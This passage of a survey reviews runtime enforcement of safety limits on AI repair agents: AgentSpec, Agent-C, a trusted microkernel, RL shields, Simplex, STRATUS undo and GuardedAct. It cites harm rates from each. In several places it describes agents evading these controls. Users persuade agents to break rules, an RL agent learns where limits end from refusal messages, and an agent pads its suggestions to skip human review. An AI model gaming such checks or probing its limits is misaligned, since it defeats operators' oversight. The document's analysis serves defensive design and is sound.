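The exclamation mark means "not", and a developer writes the test `three_others_serving` as an ordinary function. AgentSpec can respond by stopping the agent, asking a person, running a predetermined action or telling the language model to reconsider. The last response is much weaker than the other three because it leaves the decision to the program that made the mistake.

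Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, do household tasks and drive. In the household simulator, AgentSpec reduced the share of hazardous tasks the agent carried out from as much as 79% in some categories to zero, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. All eight driving scenarios ended without a traffic violation. The code agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions. Excluding 58 from two categories in which its code did not contain the intended flaw, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Wang and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs by hand and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so false alarms were fairly common.

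Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds and checking its conditions took 1.11 to 2.83 milliseconds, a tiny overhead for agents that ran for 10 to 25 seconds on average. But Wang and colleagues had used the risk descriptions to write the rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. The model had sample cases for the code rules but none for the driving rules. Some of the code rules covered only the sensitive files named in the samples. One of the household rules banned pouring any liquid, including water for a houseplant.

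The examples in AgentSpec mostly concern a single action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules about order, such as identifying a customer before opening that customer's records. Its system, Agent-C, translates the rules and the record of past actions into logical formulas. When the agent proposes an action, a solver (a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true) checks whether any continuation of the run would satisfy the rules. If none would, Agent-C rejects the action.

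Agent-C enforces its rules while the language model is generating the action. A language model produces text piece by piece and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. If a command would break a rule, Agent-C deletes it and makes the model choose again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. Companies that sell access to their models usually hide most of these probabilities, in which case Agent-C has to discard the whole answer and prompt the model again. On the small open model Qwen3-8B, this cruder method reduced the share of retail tasks completed from 42% to 37%.

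Kamath and colleagues prove that if the run has followed the rules so far and Agent-C lets an action through, the run still follows them afterwards. They tested the system on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. These are the results for the shop with the larger model Qwen3-32B:

| Enforcement | Followed all the rules | Followed the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 25.52% |
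| AgentSpec | 84.06% | 37.39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

The 100% is expected from the proof, and an enforcer that refused everything could also achieve it. The right-hand column is more informative because it shows that the agent often found a permitted way to finish the task after a refusal. The advantage over AgentSpec did not extend to airline tasks, where AgentSpec completed slightly more with the same model. In a separate test, users tried to talk the agent into breaking the rules. In the shop cases, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harm they asked for 29.41% of the time without enforcement and never with Agent-C.

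An ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no enforcement. Agent-C can also check the current state of a database, so a rule for the payment service could use a live count of replicas. But Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes that state, whereas a replica can crash at any time. If one crashed just after the count, the restart would begin with only two others serving, and the limit would already be broken.

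### Seven repair actions and a trusted kernel

Bindschaedler's system enforces limits on repairs themselves. It builds on "microreboot", a 2004 technique that restarts only the smallest failed part of a program. Even such a small restart can be disruptive in a large modern system, because many services call one another. In records from the Chinese company Alibaba, the blast radius of a restart (the number of services it affects) has a median of 8 and a maximum of 177.

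In Bindschaedler's design, three agents running on GPT-4 diagnose the fault, plan a repair and review the plan. None of them can touch the running system. Only a small trusted program, the microkernel, can do that, and it accepts plans made up of seven kinds of action:

| Action | What it does | Effect type | How the kernel recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service | Restartable | Runs it again |
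| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service | Compensatable | Restores the traffic |
| RestoreTraffic | Sends traffic back | Reversible | Drains the service again |
| CircuitBreak | Cuts off an unstable dependency | Reversible | Resets to the default |
| RateLimit | Caps incoming requests | Reversible | Removes the cap |
| Scale | Changes the capacity of a service | Reversible | Makes the opposite change |
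| RollbackConfig | Returns to earlier settings | Compensatable | Restores the previous settings |

The effect type determines what happens if something goes wrong partway through. The kernel can repeat a restartable action, and it can automatically determine how to undo a reversible one. For a compensatable action, the plan has to include the steps that make up for it. The kernel blocks actions of the irreversible type, such as deleting a database table, unless a person authorises them separately. None of the seven is irreversible. Bindschaedler points out that the types don't make an action safe, since even a reversible action can do harm before the kernel reverses it.

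The kernel also limits which services a plan may act on. A fixed algorithm with no learned component uses recent request traces to work out which services depend on which. It then calculates which services may need to restart together (the recovery group) and in what order. Services with more than 20 callers must be drained first, and a group can contain at most 30 services. On the Alibaba data, 99% of these calculations finished within 21 milliseconds. If the traces miss a dependency, the group may be too small, and the kernel will enforce the wrong scope.

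To repair replica 4, the planner could propose RollbackConfig followed by Restart. Runtime model checking would have required a model of what the rollback does to the service. The kernel doesn't need this model. It checks that the action is on its list, that the agent may use it on this service, and that there is a known way to recover if it fails. It also checks that the service belongs to the recovery group and that the plan doesn't conflict with other repairs in progress. If the kernel rejects the plan, it returns a specific reason, such as that the shopping-cart service is outside the group, and the planner has up to three attempts to correct the plan. If the kernel accepts the plan, the reviewing agent can still reject it.

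An approved plan runs as a transaction. The kernel records the start, each completed action and the outcome in a journal, so that it can finish or undo the work after a crash. Unrelated plans can run at the same time, but plans that affect the same service must run one after another. Each action affects customers immediately, unlike the changes in a database transaction, which take effect all at once. If an attempt to undo an action fails, the kernel alerts a person.

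A plan also lists preconditions, which the kernel tests when it commits the plan. One precondition could be that at least three other replicas are serving, and testing it this late would shorten the time in which a replica could crash unnoticed. But in Bindschaedler's design the planner writes the preconditions, so the shop would have to build this limit into the kernel to enforce it even when the agent leaves it out.

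### How much harm remained

Bindschaedler counts a repair as harmful if it makes response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, compared with the minute before the agent's first action. A repair that achieves nothing isn't harmful by this definition.

The first test simulated 100 incidents for each of three arrangements. With direct access to command-line tools, the agent caused harm in 77% of incidents. Restricting it to the seven actions reduced this to 24%, and adding the reviewing agent reduced it to 4%. The second test used a small but real application, a social network of ten services, in which Bindschaedler deliberately caused faults. Agents with direct access caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents, or 90%. Agents restricted to the seven actions caused no harm in 30 incidents, and those that also had the reviewer caused none in 50.

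With no harm in 50 repairs, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate still extends to about 7%. This upper end is the rate h at which 50 harmless repairs in a row would have a 2.5% chance of happening, found by solving (1 − h)⁵⁰ = 0.025. For the 30 incidents without a reviewer, the same calculation gives about 12%. Bindschaedler also reports no harm in 100 incidents covering five types of fault, which would lower the upper end to about 3.6%. However, they all took place on the same small application under light traffic, so they don't narrow the range much for a larger and busier system.

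According to Bindschaedler, the simulation gives higher harm rates than the real application because it uses worst-case assumptions about how failures spread. That may explain the gap between 24% and zero, but not why the agent with direct access did worse on the real application than in the simulation, at 90% against 77%. Until someone explains the difference, neither set of numbers is a reliable forecast for a production system. In both settings, however, direct access was dangerous and the restricted interface was much safer.

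The speed results are less favourable. Bindschaedler compared the full system with the automatic restart built into Kubernetes, using 15 incidents. For services that receive traffic from outside, automatic restart took 75.1 seconds and the agents took 73.4. For other services, automatic restart took about 10 seconds and the agents about 23. The kernel added only a tenth of a second of this delay, and the language models accounted for the remaining 13 seconds. An operator would therefore do better to leave simple crashes to Kubernetes and call the agent only when a restart hasn't helped. But the kernel can only prevent collisions between plans that pass through it, so its plans can still collide with restarts by Kubernetes and changes that engineers make by hand.

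### Harmful repairs that the enforcer allows

The 24% of repairs that still did harm weaken the claim that nobody needs to trust the agent's reasoning, because they used only approved actions on services within the permitted scope. An agent can restart a busy, healthy service, for example, or cut off a dependency that customers need. The reviewer removed most of the remaining harm in the simulation, but it is another language model and may also misjudge. The trusted interface therefore accounts for the drop from 77% to 24%, while the further drop to 4% depends on a second agent reasoning well.

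A defender of enforcement could propose better limits for the kernel, such as a rule against restarting a healthy, busy service. Each new rule makes the kernel more useful, but also larger and harder to check. Rules about whether a repair is appropriate soon require a diagnosis, so the kernel would need the kind of reasoning it was supposed to make unnecessary.

The planner in these tests was GPT-4 working from written instructions, and an RL agent trained against the kernel might behave differently. In the earlier example of a repair agent that earns more by skipping the check on serving replicas, an enforcer would block the restart whenever too few were serving, however large the reward. But training would then favour whichever accepted repairs earn the most, including harmful ones that the reward fails to penalise. The kernel's detailed refusals helped GPT-4 correct every rejected plan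 within three attempts, but an agent in training could use the same messages to learn exactly where the limits end. The harm rate with typed actions alone could therefore rise or fall, and Bindschaedler's experiments don't show which.

Bindschaedler also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but isn't malicious, and excludes corrupted telemetry. In the payment service, replica 3 might report itself healthy while failing every payment. The enforcer would count it as serving, find three replicas besides the target and approve the restart. Only two replicas would actually be working during the restart, and a crash would leave the shop with one.

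## The case for letting a learner choose only among actions calculated to be safe

An engineer who writes action limits by hand must work out in advance which repairs are dangerous in which situations. The restart limit was easy to write, but limits are harder to write for repairs that cause trouble only several steps later. A shield is an enforcer that uses a program to calculate which actions to permit. Engineers specify what must never happen and supply a model of how the system can behave, and the program determines which actions are safe in each state.

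This suits reinforcement learning because the learner can experiment freely among the safe actions. In the earlier example, training favoured skipping the check on serving replicas unless somebody set a high enough penalty for an outage. A shielded learner cannot carry out the risky restart, so nobody has to find the right penalty. As with a hand-written limit, the guarantee holds however the policy changes.

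### A game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, where the environment is everything the agent doesn't control. The agent picks an action, and then any event that the model allows can follow. The agent loses if the system ever enters a forbidden state. A state is winning if the agent can avoid forbidden states from there on, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every event that could follow leads to another winning state.

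In the payment service, with replica 4 faulty and the other three serving, the environment's worst reply is to crash a healthy replica.

| Agent's action | Serving during the action | Serving after the worst reply | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart replica 4 | 3 | 2 | Permits |
| Restart replica 2 | 2 | 1 | Forbids |
| Restart all four | 0 | 0 | Forbids |
| Wait | 3 | 2 | Permits |

These verdicts match the written restart limit, but here a program has derived them from the two-replica requirement and the model.

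The game continues after a crash, and with two replicas left, one more crash would break the requirement. The agent can therefore win only if a crashed replica always returns before another one fails. If the shop can't assume this, the environment wins from every state and no shield exists.

Inside the winning region (the set of all winning states), the shield can always allow at least one action, since a state without one wouldn't count as winning. But if the system is already outside the region when the shield takes over, for example because two replicas have failed together, no action is guaranteed to be safe. The shop then needs another rule, such as taking the least dangerous action or paging an engineer.

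### Working backwards from the harm

The restart decision requires checking only one move ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show why a shield may have to check further. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres does no immediate harm, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

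To find such limits, the program starts with every state that meets the requirement. It removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. Each removal may make other states unsafe, so the program keeps checking the remaining states until it finds no more to remove. The states left form the winning region. The tank game had 602 states, and building its shield took less than a second.

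The payment service could face a similar problem. Suppose a memory leak will crash every replica that hasn't restarted by noon, and the shop requires three of them to have restarted by then. Only one can restart at a time, and under heavy load a restart can take two minutes. Working backwards from noon, the agent must allow two minutes for each remaining restart, so it has to start the first of the three by 11:54. At that point all four replicas are still serving customers normally, but the shield forbids waiting any longer. As with any deadline, the shield has to act itself if the agent doesn't.

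Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training and doesn't know about the shield. But an agent that trains with its unsafe choices replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

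The shield also provably interferes as little as possible: it forbids an action only if some system that fits the model could then break the requirement, whatever the agent did next. Learning methods guaranteed to find the best policy without a shield will still find the best policy that the shield permits.

In a driving simulation, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training. The learner whose shield replaced unsafe choices without a penalty never crashed, and it learned faster. In Seaquest, a submarine video game, the shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen without changing the learner's score. In two small grid worlds, only unshielded robots earned negative rewards. These results show that safety need not slow learning. But the grid-world shields used exact models of their surroundings, which no operator of a payment service has.

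### Accepting a small risk

A worst-case shield forbids every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely that harm is. If the four replicas share a database that could take them all down, the shield would forbid every action. Probabilistic shields therefore permit actions whose risk is small enough. They usually model the system as a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov chain in which the agent picks an action in each state and the probabilities of the next state depend on that action.

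Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate a risk for each action, which is the probability of a violation if the agent makes the safest choices from then on. The shield permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits everything.

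If each healthy replica has a 1% chance of crashing in a given minute, restarting replica 4 carries the 0.03% risk calculated earlier. Restarting replica 2 leaves fewer than two healthy replicas if replica 1 or replica 3 crashes, which has probability 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits up to twice the lowest available risk, so it allows restarting replica 4 and blocks restarting replica 2, which is about 67 times as risky.

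A fixed threshold would be simpler, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose replica 3 has crashed as well, so only replicas 1 and 2 are serving. The risk over the next minute is at least 1.99% whatever the agent does, so a threshold of 0.1% would rule out every action, including waiting. The shield of Jansen and colleagues always permits the safest action, so the agent can still restart replica 3 or 4. The hand-written restart limit would block both restarts because neither replica has three others serving, even though restarting a replica that is already down doesn't reduce capacity.

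Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They estimated from observation how the ghosts move. The remaining dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the researchers left them out of the safety model. This cut one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They limited the shield's calculations to ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the model add up over longer periods. The table gives the share of games won during training.

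| Maze size | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Scores improved in all four mazes, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. A repair agent could fail in the same way if its shield calculates only ten minutes ahead and a leak takes an hour to fill the memory. The calculation for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core, so an operator would have to run a similar calculation before an incident.

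If the learner stops making progress, the shield lowers δ and permits riskier actions until progress resumes. This suits games better than repairs, because an agent that is stuck during an outage may have misunderstood the fault, which is a poor reason to let it take more risks.

### What a probabilistic shield cannot promise

The risk of each action is calculated on the assumption that the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, but nothing forces it to. At δ = 0.5, the payment agent may take a risk of about 0.06% in each repair. If it took that much risk every time, it would have about a 45% chance of breaking the requirement at least once in a thousand repairs, compared with 26% if it always chose the safest action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that shields of this kind do not guarantee any limit on the overall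 risk.

They also prove that no shield can both keep the overall risk below a limit and allow every policy that respects that limit. Suppose half of all incidents are database faults and half are network faults, and the shop accepts a 1% chance of an outage per incident. Each kind of fault has a slow repair that is always safe and a fast one that causes an outage 2% of the time. An agent that uses the fast repair for only one kind of fault has an overall risk of 1%, which is acceptable whichever kind it is. But a shield that allows both of these policies must allow the fast repair for both kinds of fault, and an agent that always uses it has a risk of 2%.

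During a database incident, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in a network incident. If it permits the fast repair in both cases, the total risk may exceed the limit. If it blocks the fast repair in either case, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Worst-case shields avoid this conflict because they don't have to divide a permitted amount of risk between cases.

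Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in every situation that didn't arise. This keeps the overall risk within the limit, but in their experiments it gave the agent no more freedom than a worst-case shield did. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in those situations, and intervenes only when the risk taken so far exceeds the limit. In practice it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

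The more promising method builds the shield from logs of past decisions. It starts by permitting only the safest actions and adds one logged decision at a time, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. Each new version takes effect in the next run, because changing the shield during a run can break the guarantee. The method needs many logged decisions, and their order matters because a permission that is seldom useful may use up some of the allowed risk and leave too little for a better one later.

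### Switching to a simple controller in time

Calculating a shield means considering everything an agent might do. The Simplex design, a form of runtime assurance, requires less. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system. Engineers also build a much simpler controller and prove that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states. A switching rule gives the simpler controller control before the system leaves that set. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to start braking while it can still stop before the edge.

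*Runtime Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing designs of this kind have two weaknesses. The simple controller relies on a fixed model, which may be wrong in new conditions, and the learner gains nothing from being overruled. The paper's system has a learning "student", a verified "teacher" and a coordinator that switches between them.

Engineers first define a safety set, the range in which the system must stay. For a walking robot, this meant keeping its speed within 0.3 metres per second of the target speed and its height within 15 centimetres of the target height. A smaller safety envelope inside this set contains the states s for which sᵀPs ≤ 1, where s lists the robot's deviations from its targets and the matrix P determines the envelope's shape. When the robot leaves the envelope, the coordinator gives the teacher control before the robot gets to the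 edge of the safety set.

The teacher updates its equations of motion from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new control rule in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. It then steers the robot back towards the envelope for a set number of steps. The system stores the teacher's actions and their rewards in the student's training data in place of the student's own, so the student learns from each correction.

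Cao and colleagues first tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. In the runs they show, their system never left the safety set, while two other learning methods did, with or without a Simplex fallback. The teacher rarely had to intervene after about 15 episodes. They then used a real four-legged robot that had to walk at 0.35 metres per second, although its policy had been trained in simulation at 0.6. The robot left the safe range when it ran this policy without the teacher, but stayed within it when the teacher was on. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, the student could keep the robot walking safely with the teacher switched off. The robot also coped with kicks, side pushes and a load of about four pounds dropped on its back.

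The robot trial is better evidence than simulation alone that a system can learn safely in real conditions, though it covers only a few minutes of walking and a few disturbances. Cao and colleagues say that their system tolerates "unknown unknowns", but their proof requires a bound on how fast the error in the teacher's model can change from one state to another. The proof also requires the sensors, hardware and operating system to work correctly.

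### From robots to payment services

*Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) proposed WiseML, a related design for self-adaptive systems. A reinforcement learner chooses adaptations, and a runtime checker predicts their effects using an abstract model that it keeps up to date. The checker blocks actions that would probably break an invariant and lowers the learner's reward for choosing them. In a critical situation, the system could switch to a safety mode.

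The 2018 proposal contained no experiments. Mallozzi, Castellano and Pelliccione later reported, in *A runtime monitoring framework to enforce invariants on reinforcement learning agents*, that their checkers blocked dangerous actions in every randomly generated test environment and helped the learner reach its goal faster. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Mallozzi, 2018) describes an early version of these tests, which took place in simple grid worlds. The tests support combining a checker with a learner, but a grid world is much simpler than a payment service.

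Software operations differ from robots and grid worlds in ways that affect a shield. A robot's equations of motion stay much the same from day to day, but a cloud system's behaviour depends on which services call one another, and each new release can change that. Restarting a service can affect many others, as the Alibaba records showed, so a shield whose model leaves out those services can permit a restart that causes an outage elsewhere. Predictions can also go out of date while the checker is still working. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that turns red while a car's checker is still deciding whether the car can cross the junction.

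Model errors are especially serious in the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the agent counts as having won the game, and the shield then allows every action. An operations team would do better to treat such an event as an alarm, stop the agent and page an engineer.

One response, proposed in *ProSh* (2025), is to replace the engineer's model with a learned component, called a critic, that estimates the risk of actions. The method's guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and the theory mainly covers environments without randomness. In a payment service, engineers would have to trust another learned program instead of a model they can inspect.

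A more promising response is to keep the model but make it very coarse. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the model only has to be conservative, allowing everything the real system might do. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the requirement. The only input to their driving shield, for instance, was which side of the car was close to a wall. A shield for the payment service could track only how many of the four replicas are serving, restarting or out of service, which gives 15 possible states. This model wouldn't need to change if a new release changed which services call one another, but the shield would still need a correct count of serving replicas.

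Such a shield could also permit repairs that nobody has modelled in detail, because the engineer needs to know only how much capacity an action could remove at most. For example, rolling back replica 4's settings takes at most one replica out of service, so the shield can treat it like a restart. The shield would still have to refuse any command whose maximum effect on capacity is unknown.

A coarse model is either too strict or incomplete. If it includes the possibility that a shared database takes down all four replicas at once, the winning region is empty. If it leaves this event out, the shield can be useful in everyday operation, but its guarantee no longer holds once the database fails.

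Finding a safe fallback is harder. ENTRUST's underwater vehicle could stop, but stopping a payment service would cause the outage that the shop wanted to avoid. Waiting doesn't help when a memory leak is about to crash every replica. The best candidate may be the older kind of repair loop with written rules, which engineers can verify, as ActivFORMS and ENTRUST showed. It could keep enough replicas serving while its assumptions held, but it couldn't correct a fault like replica 4's bad setting.

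## The case for making every repair reversible

Model checkers, enforcers and shields all require someone to work out beforehand what makes a repair dangerous, which nobody can do completely for a system as changeable as the payment service. An operator could instead let the agent try a repair, measure whether the service got better or worse, and undo the repair if it got worse. Engineers would then need to recognise a worse state and know how to reverse the repair, but they wouldn't have to predict its effects.

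The argument is strongest for unfamiliar faults, which usually take some experimenting to fix. If mistakes are easy to undo, an agent can try a second and a third idea, as an engineer would. Reversing a repair works regardless of what caused the agent's mistake, as an enforced limit does.

### From e-mail servers to sagas

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) made this case for human operators, whose errors caused roughly 20% to 50% of outages in the studies it cites. Brown and Patterson built an undo system for an e-mail server that works in three steps. Rewind restores the whole machine, including the operating system, from a snapshot taken before the damage. Repair lets the operator change anything. Replay then repeats the users' requests since the snapshot, so that a message the faulty server lost still arrives. They put no limits on the repair step because, they argued, a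 fixed list of actions would fail in the new situations where operators need help most.

Rewinding everything is impractical when other work already depends on the change. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) develops an alternative for long-running database transactions. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction that counteracts its effects. If the sequence doesn't finish, the database runs the compensating transactions for the steps already taken.

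Compensation doesn't always restore the original state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 paper by Korth, Eliezer Levy and Abraham Silberschatz, gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase. The shop can refund the money, but it may already have ordered new stock and added the customer to its mailing list. It then has to decide whether to reverse those steps too.

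### How STRATUS undoes a repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an undo system for repair agents that work on Kubernetes. The system has four agents. One detects failures, one diagnoses them, one plans and carries out repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. A state machine with no learned component determines which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can read telemetry but cannot change anything. The undo agent works through a list and makes no judgements.

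STRATUS lets its repairing agent use a much wider range of commands than Bindschaedler's seven typed actions, but it refuses commands it cannot reverse, such as deleting a namespace (a whole group of services), and replaces some others with safer versions. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session, because the agent would wait for input that never comes. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the commands from the version running on GPT-4o would have hung.

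Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the affected part of the system on a stack. To undo a repair, it restores the saved states one at a time, starting with the latest. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy because engineers describe the state they want, such as four replicas, and Kubernetes adjusts the system until it matches. STRATUS only has to resubmit the old description.

To decide whether a repair made matters worse, STRATUS uses a severity score for each state s:

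μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × capacity lost

The weights can be any positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. STRATUS runs each repair as a transaction of at most 20 commands. It keeps the repair if severity is no higher afterwards, and otherwise undoes all of it.

Suppose the shop chooses weights of 1 for each alert, 3 for each broken agreement and 5 for each lost replica. Replica 4's fault has triggered two alerts, broken one agreement about failed payments and removed one replica from service, so severity is 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. The agent diagnoses a database problem and changes the connection settings of every replica, and replica 1 fails too. There are now four alerts, one broken agreement and two lost replicas, so severity rises to 4 + 3 + 10 = 17 and STRATUS restores the old settings. On its next attempt, the agent rolls back replica 4's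 settings and restarts it. Severity drops to 0, so STRATUS keeps the repair.

The choice of weights can change whether STRATUS keeps a repair. A repair that clears two alerts but loses a replica raises severity by 3 under these weights, so STRATUS would undo it. If each alert counted 3 instead of 1, the same repair would lower severity by 1, and STRATUS would keep it.

### What Transactional No-Regression proves

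Chen and colleagues call their guarantee Transactional No-Regression. If severity was b when the detection agent found the failure, it is at most b whenever no transaction is in progress. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- No transaction exceeds the maximum number of commands.

The proof tracks severity from its starting value, b. Reading telemetry doesn't change severity, a repair that STRATUS keeps doesn't raise it, and undoing a repair returns it to its level before the repair. So no series of complete transactions can raise severity above b, however badly the agent reasons. This guarantee is about recovery, but the limit of 20 commands doesn't determine how many minutes recovery will take.

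Chen and colleagues' rule keeps repairs that leave severity unchanged as well as those that reduce it, although they describe severity as decreasing steadily. An agent could therefore satisfy the guarantee, use all nine of its permitted retries, and leave the service as broken as before.

The guarantee also does not cover the time during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Both examples satisfy Transactional No-Regression because the other agents see only the states before and after, but customers use the service while severity is at 30.

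The proof also assumes that only the agents change the system. If replica 2 crashes on its own while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, severity rises above b even though no agent did anything wrong. A crash during a good repair could make STRATUS undo the repair, and an unrelated problem that clears up during a bad repair could hide the damage it did.

Severity can also miss harm that triggers no alert. STRATUS therefore declares a failure fixed only after checking that the original alert has cleared, test requests succeed and all components are healthy. In one benchmark problem, every component looked healthy but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so the agent kept looking. It found that the service was running the wrong program file and fixed it. These checks would still miss a repair that damaged old order records, unless a test request happened to read them.

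### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, in which an agent must repair faults introduced into running cloud applications. They also tested a version without undo, in which each new attempt started from the state the last one had left, and a version limited to one attempt per problem. The table shows how many problems each version solved with GPT-4o.

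| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

On AIOpsLab, retries helped STRATUS very little unless it first undid the changes from the failed attempt. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and five or more times on over 30%. The best competing agent, which had no way to undo its changes, solved six problems.

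Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected program removed the fault, because the tool that had introduced the fault didn't recognise the restarted copy. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults such as bad settings. ITBench is therefore weak evidence for or against undo.

That leaves 13 problems as the main evidence, and the result depends on the model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS solved only three of them even with undo. Undo gives an agent more chances, but the agent still has to find the right repair. The extra attempts also take time. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per problem on AIOpsLab, where the best competitor averaged 223, and almost 29 minutes on ITBench. The benchmarks count solved problems, so they don't show how much harm the failed attempts would have done to customers before the agent undid them.

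### Scoring a repair before it runs

An operator could reduce that harm by estimating beforehand how much a repair might disrupt and how easily the system could reverse it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that does this. A language model suggests several repairs from a list of five types. GuardedAct tries each one in a sandbox, a simplified copy of the system, by replaying the last five minutes of telemetry and simulating the next 60 seconds.

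The sandbox computes a blast radius B for each repair, which here is a weighted score rather than a count of services. For every service within three steps of the target, GuardedAct multiplies the service's share of traffic (from 0 to 1) by the fraction of the simulation in which it performs badly, then adds these products to get B. A service performs badly if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

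Suppose restarting a replica would disrupt checkout (traffic weight 0.8) for 15 of the 60 seconds and order history (traffic weight 0.4) for 30. Then B = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.

GuardedAct combines this with a reversibility score r for the type of repair:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Cai and colleagues set r from 30 hand-labelled past recoveries. Bindschaedler's kernel sorts actions into effect types, whereas Cai and colleagues give each type of action a value of r: 0.90 for rolling back settings, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining a service and 0.10 for a restart. A repair runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person.

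Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs the model suggested for the same incident. If the restart is the most disruptive suggestion, B equals Bmax, its confidence is 0.10 and a person has to review it. If the model also suggests draining the whole payment service, with a B of 1.0, the restart's B is 0.4 of Bmax. Its confidence rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and it runs without review. Adding a more disruptive suggestion makes the restart look safer without changing its risk. An agent rewarded for acting without review could learn to add such suggestions.

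A fixed Bmax would solve this problem. GuardedAct could take it from the 50 past incidents whose blast radii it already uses to label repairs as low, medium or high risk. But a fixed maximum might not remove another weakness in the formula. Rolling back settings scores at least 0.90 whenever B is no larger than Bmax, so it runs automatically however many services it disrupts in the simulation.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application with 30 running components, introducing each of five kinds of fault 100 times. "Collateral damage" in the table is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

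| | Model acts directly | Five repair types, no sandbox | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks | 55.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |

GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to human reviewers, which the other methods didn't have, so some of the improvement may come from the reviewers. Cai and colleagues don't describe how the trials represented these reviewers. Recovery took about a minute on average, which leaves little time for a person to consider a repair.

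Two of their other results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the recovery rate to 94%, with only 5% of actions still going to a person. But removing the threshold reduced the recovery rate by 14 to 20 percentage points compared with the full system. Letting the last 5% of actions through should not have made such a large difference. The results support trying repairs in a sandbox first, but they are a poor basis for choosing a threshold. Cai and colleagues also note that a repair on the wrong service can look safe in the sandbox and run anyway.

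### Letting agents take only reversible actions alone

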